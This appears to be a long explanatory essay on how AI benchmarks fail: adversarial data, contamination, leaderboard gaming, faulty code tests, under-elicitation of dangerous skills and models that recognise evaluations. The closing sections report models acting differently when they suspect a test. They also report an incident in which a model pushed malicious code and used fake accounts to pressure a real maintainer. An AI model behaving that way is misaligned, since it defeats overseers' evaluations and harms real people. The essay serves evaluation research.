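Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI and the image benchmark CIFAR-10 to see whether stalling happens outside specially constructed cases. They kept only items a first model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. In each round, a program gave more weight to the items the latest model had failed. Over 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10, the majority vote's average error levelled off above zero.

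Runs whose early rounds resembled the theoretical bad case tended to end with more errors (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68 in the two experiments). The models were tiny, at 120,000 weights for SNLI compared with BERT's 340 million, and nobody wrote new items. The simulations make the stall more plausible but are weak evidence about how soon it would affect a large pretrained model.

### Gains and losses from adversarial training data

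Organisations still use adversarial competition to produce training data. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), by an Amazon team, for example, presents a competition for generating conversations to train language models. Experiments on older question-answering and NLI models suggest that adversarially produced data help on some tests but not on others.

Bartolo and colleagues compared adversarial questions with ordinary ones from SQuAD, but different workers had written the two sets in different years. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed these differences by randomly assigning workers to write either questions that would fool a model or ordinary questions. They then trained models on each kind.

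Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. On 12 test sets from other sources, they usually did worse than models trained on the ordinary questions. Writers were randomly assigned to one kind of question or the other, so the method of collection is the likely cause. Kaushik and Kiela, who worked on the study, had also helped write the paper that proposed Dynabench, so the result did not come from opponents of the idea.

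The experiment had only one round of writing, but Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that the benefits depend on many rounds. They report the 20-round NLI experiment on ten passages that Kiela described in a talk. Its comparison group also wrote items for 20 rounds, but without trying to defeat a model.

After the first four rounds, models trained on the ordinary items performed better. By the end, models trained on the adversarial items made 26 percent fewer errors on a test written by experts. For example, if a model trained on the ordinary items made 30 errors per 100 test items, one trained on the adversarial items would have made about 22.

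The two studies agree where they overlap, since one ran a single round and the other also found that ordinary data did better at first. This is probably because one round of adversarial items covers only what the target currently gets wrong, while ordinary writing covers more of the task. As the target changes over many rounds, the adversarial items cover more of the task too. However, the studies used different tasks, so the number of rounds may not fully explain the difference in their results.

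The two studies also used different tests. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested models on text from 12 other sources, whereas Wallace and colleagues found the 26 percent improvement on an expert test made for their experiment. In the latter study, adversarial data gave no advantage on HANS or on the part of MNLI that comes from unfamiliar kinds of text. Twenty rounds therefore removed the early disadvantage on the expert test, but there is little evidence that they improved performance on text from other sources.

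This long experiment also suggests that it is risky to use the theory of dynamic benchmarks as a forecast. The theory guarantees a gain in the first three rounds, after which progress may stop. In the experiment, adversarial data did worse than an equal amount of new ordinary writing after four rounds but better after 20. The two are compatible, because the theory describes a worst case for a vote among models and does not compare these kinds of data. But organisers who stopped after three rounds because of the theory might have missed the benefit.

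Kiela and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data, the approach used for ANLI. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa kept its SQuAD score when trained on SQuAD and the adversarial questions together, which supports mixing as a way to avoid losing old skills. Kiela and colleagues warn that this balance may not hold if one kind of item greatly outnumbers the other. Mixing also can't ensure that a model improves on text that neither kind covers.

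## Other remedies: fresh questions, hidden tests and better data

The call for dynamic tests combines three independent choices: whether to keep or renew the items, whether to take them from the same source as the training data, and whether to select them because a particular model got them wrong. Three newer tests help to separate these choices. GSM1k is a set of school mathematics problems that people wrote in 2024 to match an older set. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on models' answers.

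| Test | Items | Same source as the training data? | Selected because a model failed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, MNLI | Fixed | Yes | No |
| New Wikipedia questions for SQuAD | New, written once | Yes | No |
| HANS, contrast sets | Fixed | No | No |
| AdvGLUE | Fixed | No | Mostly |
| ANLI today | Fixed | Only for models trained on ANLI | Yes |
| Dynabench | Renewed in rounds | Partly | Yes |
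| GSM1k | New, written once | As close as its makers could get | No |
| LiveBench | Renewed in part | No training set | Partly |
| Chatbot Arena | New requests all the time | No training set | No |

HANS and contrast sets exposed brittleness in models even though their items never changed and their writers did not select them based on a model's answers. Models scored almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones. Fixed items were therefore not the main fault of SQuAD or MNLI, but they can cause other problems, each of which needs its own remedy.

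### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. It became a bigger worry once developers trained models on large parts of the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers.

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for runs of words from the test, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for OLMo. A search using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can also find paraphrased copies. Developers use both methods to remove test items before training.

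Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it included test items. A model may give the exact text of a test item an unusually high probability, or supply a missing part of a question that it could not have guessed. It may also do better on problems published before its training data end than on newer ones. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models' scores fell sharply on newer problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. On older problems, success closely tracked how often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

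Another method is to reword the items and see whether scores fall. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tried this on about 600 school science questions with two small models, each answering questions that the other had reworded. Their scores fell by 6 to 10 points. As with other rewording tests, brittleness or bad paraphrases could explain the drop instead of memorised wording. Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information.

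### New problems to match old ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked scores on GSM8k by commissioning new problems rather than paraphrasing existing ones. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. The researchers then selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

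People could barely tell the old and new problems apart. Given four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models with training data from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on them at nearly every size, while the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

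To find out whether memorised test items caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the GSM8k test:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a token of the problem, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it and $c$ is the number of characters. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. The paper reports it as 0.36, in one place as a rank correlation and in another as a squared rank correlation. Either way, well over half of the variation in the drops has some other source.

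Results for individual models also suggest that copies of the test in the training data do not fully explain the drops. One Mistral-based model had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8k problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. Removing copies of the test from the training data would not prevent either practice.

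### A benchmark with dated questions

A matched set like GSM1k gives a clean comparison only once, whereas LiveBench is meant to keep its questions continuously fresh. It has 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions, many of which draw on recent material. In one task, a program inserts typing errors into the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. Programs score the answers against a key, so the results don't depend on human taste or another model's judgement.

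White and colleagues plan to replace about a sixth of the 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest tasks and those easiest for current models. They also plan to keep the newest questions private for a month.

After two updates, they reported rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions, and average scores had fallen by about 1.2 percent. The stable ranking is less impressive than it looks because at least 86 percent of the questions stayed the same each time. The first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132. The models also ranged from tiny to very large, so a few new questions were unlikely to change their order much.

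A test with new questions can also keep its old weaknesses. If the task format stays the same, developers can train on thousands of similar examples without seeing a test item, and any shortcut in the format still works. Requiring an answer key excludes requests such as writing a travel guide. And somebody has to keep producing questions and running up to 50 models on about 200 of them every month.

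### Hidden tests

Hiding the test answers, as GLUE and SuperGLUE already did, makes it harder to tune a model to a test by trial and error. But the replications on SQuAD found that years of reuse had done little to inflate scores, so there was little of this problem to fix on the older benchmarks.

A stricter version hides the questions too. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95 percent on it. But to test a company's model, they had to send the problems to the company's servers. They doubted that companies would train on the problems, but kept some extra ones out of the test in case of a leak.

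Hidden tests also require trust in the organisers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts an evaluation as private if its organisers hide any part of the process, which covers both company-made tests and public-vote sites such as Chatbot Arena. Outsiders can't find bad labels like those in MultiRC unless they can read the items. Organisers who promise to publish the items later at least allow a delayed check.

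### Better writing, checking and coverage

To remove shortcuts, test makers have to change how they write and check the items. Even simple items need checking. For GSM1k, a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and a third of the 2,108 original problems did not pass this stage.

Faulty checks can also make a test look harder than it is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rejected working solutions on many of the tasks that models often failed.

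Checking the labels doesn't remove clues such as the word "nobody" in SNLI, though. To find those, researchers have to test models on only part of the input or edit examples so that the correct answer reverses, and experts who can write such edits cost more than crowdworkers.

If the fault is narrow coverage, the obvious repair is to add sources. Amazon reviews revealed a weakness in SQuAD models that more Wikipedia questions could not have shown. Adding more of the same is less useful, according to Oh (2026), in *Position*, an analysis of ten public leaderboards in language, vision, audio and other fields. Oh compared the top models in pairs and called the leader's advantage fragile if any of these was true:

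- the average lead was at most 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks;
- the leader won on 60 percent of the tasks or fewer;
- removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order.

More than half of the comparisons were fragile. On MMLU, the rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, and Oh concludes that adding similar tasks does not make a ranking more stable.

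That last result is nearly automatic, because none of the three measures systematically improves as the number of tasks grows. An average lead of 0.2 standard deviations is about half a standard error with 7 subjects and one and a half standard errors with 57, so extra subjects can help show that a small average lead is real. But they can't turn it into a lead on most kinds of task.

### Votes instead of an answer key

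Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and now calls itself Arena, does without fixed items altogether. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that it beats model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

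On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had an unfair advantage. A company could test many variants of a model in private, publish only the best and withdraw the rest. Every score contains some luck, so the best of several will on average be too high. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants in the month before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

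To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was just noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it chooses its highest score. The dispute is over how large the gain is and how long it lasts.

Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the gain. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

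New votes remove the effect of luck but not the advantage of a variant that voters really prefer. Arena sees no reason to remove that advantage, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether the preferred variant is better in any other way depends on what people vote for. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

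Companies also receive the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 percent. To test how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned one small model three times, each time with a different share of Arena data. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

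| Share of Arena data in the fine-tuning | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could get much better at answering open requests without improving on it. Arena objects that the result isn't a gain on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set with a language model as the judge.

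Requests to the live site also change less from month to month than they seem to. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. Over longer periods, though, requests change a great deal, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. The share in languages other than English, for example, rose from 24 to 44 percent in under two years. A model that the site retires keeps a score based on the earlier mix of requests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 models as retired.

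Arena has since changed some of its rules. As of 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises a public list of retired models and, for any model tested before release, marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants in private and receive conversation data from those tests. The site does not publish the scores of variants that companies never release, although publishing them was the critics' first demand.

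### How 60 benchmarks aged

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the features that keep a benchmark useful. They collected 60 text benchmarks, mostly from the reports of major developers, and recorded features such as age, size, language and who wrote the items. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest possible score and too close together to be reliably told apart.

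Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items. An index near 1 means the top five are close together. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

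The count depends heavily on the formula's use of $\sqrt{n}$ where an ordinary standard error uses $n$. The index therefore treats a test of 500 items as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. They regard a gap as statistically clear when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The table shows how $R$ changes if every item counts.

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index | $R$ as published | $R$ with every item counted |
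|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 still do not separate their top models, but LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new questions, now does. The figure of "nearly half" is therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, although only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

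LiveBench tops this table, which is a problem for the idea that fresh questions keep a test informative. Its leading models scored close together at about 79 percent, well short of a perfect score. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a task that models have mastered from one where they are all stuck. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and think it applies to LiveBench.

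In an analysis of all the features together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Size predicts saturation partly because the formula for the index includes $n$. Age alone showed only a weak trend, which could be due to chance: 43 percent of benchmarks under two years old had saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five. Popularity added little once the researchers allowed for age. Neither open-ended answers nor a wider range of languages clearly reduced saturation.

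Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and some had lasted for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, so this is modest evidence that having experts write the questions helps.

Private test sets made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. With so few, a single benchmark changes the saturated share by 25 percentage points, so even a large benefit could go unnoticed. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether hiding a test works, because a hidden test can prevent inflated scores and still saturate when several models become equally good at it.

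### Cost, comparability and gaming

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparison over time | How developers can still game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set matched to an old one | Writing and matching the items | Good, if old models take both sets | Training on similar problems |
| Regular renewal | New questions and repeated testing | Requires running old models again | Training on the task formats |
| Hidden test | Outsiders can't check the items | Good while the test stays secret | Repeated submissions, or saving the questions |
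| Expert-written fixed test | Experts' time | Good | Training on the published items |
| Many sources | More datasets to maintain | Good if the mix stays the same | Tuning to the sources that count most |
| Public votes | A steady supply of voters | Poor when requests change and old models retire | Testing many variants, or training for style |

Changing a test's questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because a higher score may reflect an easier test. But if the questions stay the same, a higher score may reflect leaked answers. A tester can reduce both risks by keeping one part of the test fixed and hidden, renewing another part and reporting the two scores separately. If a new model improves only on the fixed part, the answers to that part may have leaked. If every model scores lower on the renewed part, including old models that the tester has run again, the new questions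 are probably harder.

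## What follows for testing the most capable and potentially dangerous systems

BERT could label a sentence or pick out a phrase, so an inflated score did little harm beyond some misleading headlines. Today's models work as agents that write and run programs, use online tools and can work for hours without help. Developers and governments use test results to decide how to release them. Bad answer keys and narrow coverage still distort scores, but the harm now depends on what people conclude from those scores.

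### Three claims and their costly errors

People use test results to support claims that an agent can do useful work, cannot do dangerous work, or behaves safely. For each of these claims, errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

| Claim | More harmful error | Common causes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do useful work | Score too high | Leaked answers, checks that pass unusable work | Customers, and whoever repairs the work |
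| It cannot do dangerous work | Score too low | Weak prompts, missing tools, a small computing budget | People whom somebody could attack with the system's help |
| It behaves safely | Score too high | Few scenarios, models that recognise tests | Users and bystanders |

The opposite errors also do harm. A test that understates usefulness leads customers to pass over a good tool, and one that overstates danger may delay a harmless product. But a developer who loses sales this way can investigate the test and dispute it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack had no part in the testing.

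A single benchmark can be used to support more than one of these claims. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, both to show what its models could do for programmers and to track coding skills under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A faulty check that rejects working code makes a model look less useful than it is, which is a minor harm, but it may also make the model look less dangerous than it is, which could be a serious one.

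### Code that passes and code that people can use

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

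One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so many correct solutions fail.

The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the share of flawed problems at only 5 to 10 percent.

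The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, and each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If leaked knowledge explained all 31, it would account for 6.2 points of that model's score, which is more than the 6 points the record had risen in the previous six months.

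Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody could tell from the total whether it was too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some tests accept incomplete repairs, but the reviewing engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Models probably also guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out.

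Even a sound automatic test checks only part of what a user needs. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compares test results with a full review of the code. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

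The researchers then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed. None was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, a third of the time the original work had taken. The sample was small, though, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

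METR (2026) later ran a larger study in which four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent approval scores 50 percent. This adjustment reduced the gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24.

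All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how useful the models were when used this way, but poor evidence of what they could not do.

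### What a failure proves about danger

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous needs much stronger evidence. Somebody planning an attack can try many prompts, add tools, fine-tune an open-weight model and pay for more computing. Testers use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to bring out a model's full ability. If they try less hard than an attacker would, which is called under-elicitation, a low score may reflect their limited effort rather than the model's limits.

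A model's computing budget can determine whether it passes a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. UK AISI found that no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could succeed with more.

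A model's test score can depend on how much computing it is allowed to use. The Decoder, a news site, reported that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks only when they used more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25 percent when the token budget grew from one million to ten million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two simulated networks, found that performance kept rising with more computing, without reaching a plateau.

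Testers sometimes have a good reason to limit how many tokens a model can use. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI caps its narrower cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models fairly. But to estimate the worst a model could do, testers need a more generous limit. UK AISI reports that even with the cap, two recent models succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on its longest narrow tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so those tests can no longer show the limits of the models' abilities.

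How much a failure proves depends on the chance that the test would have revealed the skill if the model had it. Call this chance $q$, and let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill. If a model without the skill always fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the skill even though it failed:

$$P(\text{has the skill} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

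The table starts from even odds, with $p$ at 50 percent.

| Chance that the test would reveal the skill | Chance that a model that failed still has it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

On The Last Ones, $q$ was zero for budgets below 30 million tokens, at least for the models tested, so failing with a smaller budget proved nothing. Repeating the test helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons, so a hundred runs that all lack the same necessary tool are little better than one.

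*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends measuring $q$ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the skill. If the test fails to reveal the skill in that model, a new model's failure is not reassuring. The paper also warns that a test is worthless if models without the skill pass it just as often. An exam on laboratory methods, for example, might reward memorised facts that are no help in a laboratory.

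Positive controls are hardest to find for the dangerous skills where testers need them most. If no existing model has such a skill, testers have to use a model with a lesser skill, and methods that detect the lesser skill might not work as well on the greater one.

Some developers have promised to match attackers' efforts when testing their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to base its elicitation on the resources available to the attackers it has in mind. The review scores this commitment at 75 percent and recommends more detail, such as how much computing the company would use for fine-tuning.

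### When a model recognises the test

Claims about safe behaviour concern what a model tends to do rather than the most it can do. To test such a claim, a tester might put an agent in a simulated office, give it a chance to do something it shouldn't and record whether it does.

A model with a perfect test score may still fail on rare occasions. If it passes 1,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. This bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, just as models' scores on SQuAD did not carry over to questions about Amazon reviews.

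Some models now also notice that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the same findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), quotes Google's Gemini 4 Argon as writing that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

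The shortcuts found in 2019 worked the same way in tests and in ordinary use. BERT matched words on HANS and would have done the same with a similar sentence from a customer. Once researchers suspected the shortcut, they could write sentences that exposed it, and the failures they saw were the ones users would meet. A model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test is responding to cues that all tests may share and ordinary work lacks. Fresh questions, hidden questions and questions written to fool the model don't remove this problem, because they can still look like tests.

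Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. Let $f_s$ be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects one, and $f_u$ its rate when it does not. Its overall rate of bad behaviour is then

$$F = r f_s + (1-r) f_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of the tasks it classifies as likely tests and in 5 percent of other tasks. If it classifies 96 percent of evaluation tasks but only 2 percent of ordinary tasks as likely tests, it misbehaves in about 0.3 percent of evaluation tasks and 4.9 percent of ordinary tasks. A larger evaluation would measure the 0.3 percent rate more precisely but would not measure the rate in ordinary tasks.

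Only the 96 percent figure in this example was measured, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it is one. Recognizing a test does no harm if $f_s$ and $f_u$ are equal, or if the model suspects tests just as often in ordinary work. The 96 percent figure alone therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of the test.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed Anthropic's own measurements. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43 percent of them, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a specific choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that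 information, outsiders can't correct the safety results for the effect.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in recreations of the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

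Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. The July incident supports this advice, since the people were real and the model acted anyway.

Good results are also open to dispute. Newer Claude models behaved better in the recreated scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The explanations under discussion are better training, in which case the improvement should carry over to ordinary use, and awareness of the test, in which case it may not.

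### Forecasts that doubted too much

Despite these problems, the record of forecasts suggests that it would have been a mistake to discount reports of progress altogether. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. The people who guessed too low included AI researchers, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd, a writer who was more optimistic than most, also guessed too low on several measures.

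| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

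Three of these measures are test results, so they could have the same faults as older benchmarks. Revenue and solutions to open mathematical problems do not depend on an answer key, and an open problem has no published answer to memorise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

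Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly on the view that models might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack new insights. This doubt proved wrong in mathematics, but it was reasonable. Similar doubts had proved right about SQuAD and MNLI, where success did not carry over to other texts or sentence patterns.

Faulty benchmarks can even hide progress. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but anyone who followed only SWE-bench Verified would have seen the best score rise by 6 points in six months and might have concluded that models were levelling off. SWE-Bench Pro had many broken tasks too, but they can't explain a gain of 57 points unless models also became much better at getting past them. Bowman warned that critics could understate progress by relying on old evidence, and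 new evidence from a saturated test can lead to the same mistake.

Some forecasts were too high, and others were about right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to 75 percent. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or national income by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Models can make rapid progress on difficult tasks before they change much of the economy, and METR's unusable patches are one example of what may slow that change.

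### What developers and public testers do now

To test how well models do useful work, OpenAI now favours private tasks written by experts. Its GDPval benchmark uses tasks from people who work in each field, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole instead of running automatic checks. This approach costs more, but it reduces leaks and can catch work that passes a test but is unusable. OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for broken test items. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 tasks, while human engineers found 249, so the agents are a helpful first check but miss some faults.

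In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular advise testers to use large token budgets when testing for dangerous skills. METR has asked developers for information that outsiders can't get from a score. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. This method depends on the developer answering truthfully.

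When public testers assess safe behaviour, they try to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and, separately, whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. UK AISI acknowledges that it can try only a limited number of scenarios.

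Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem, because ordinary tasks are not staged. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four methods that OpenAI combines: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real use still can't replace tests for rare and severe dangers, because relying on it would mean waiting for the first case to happen.

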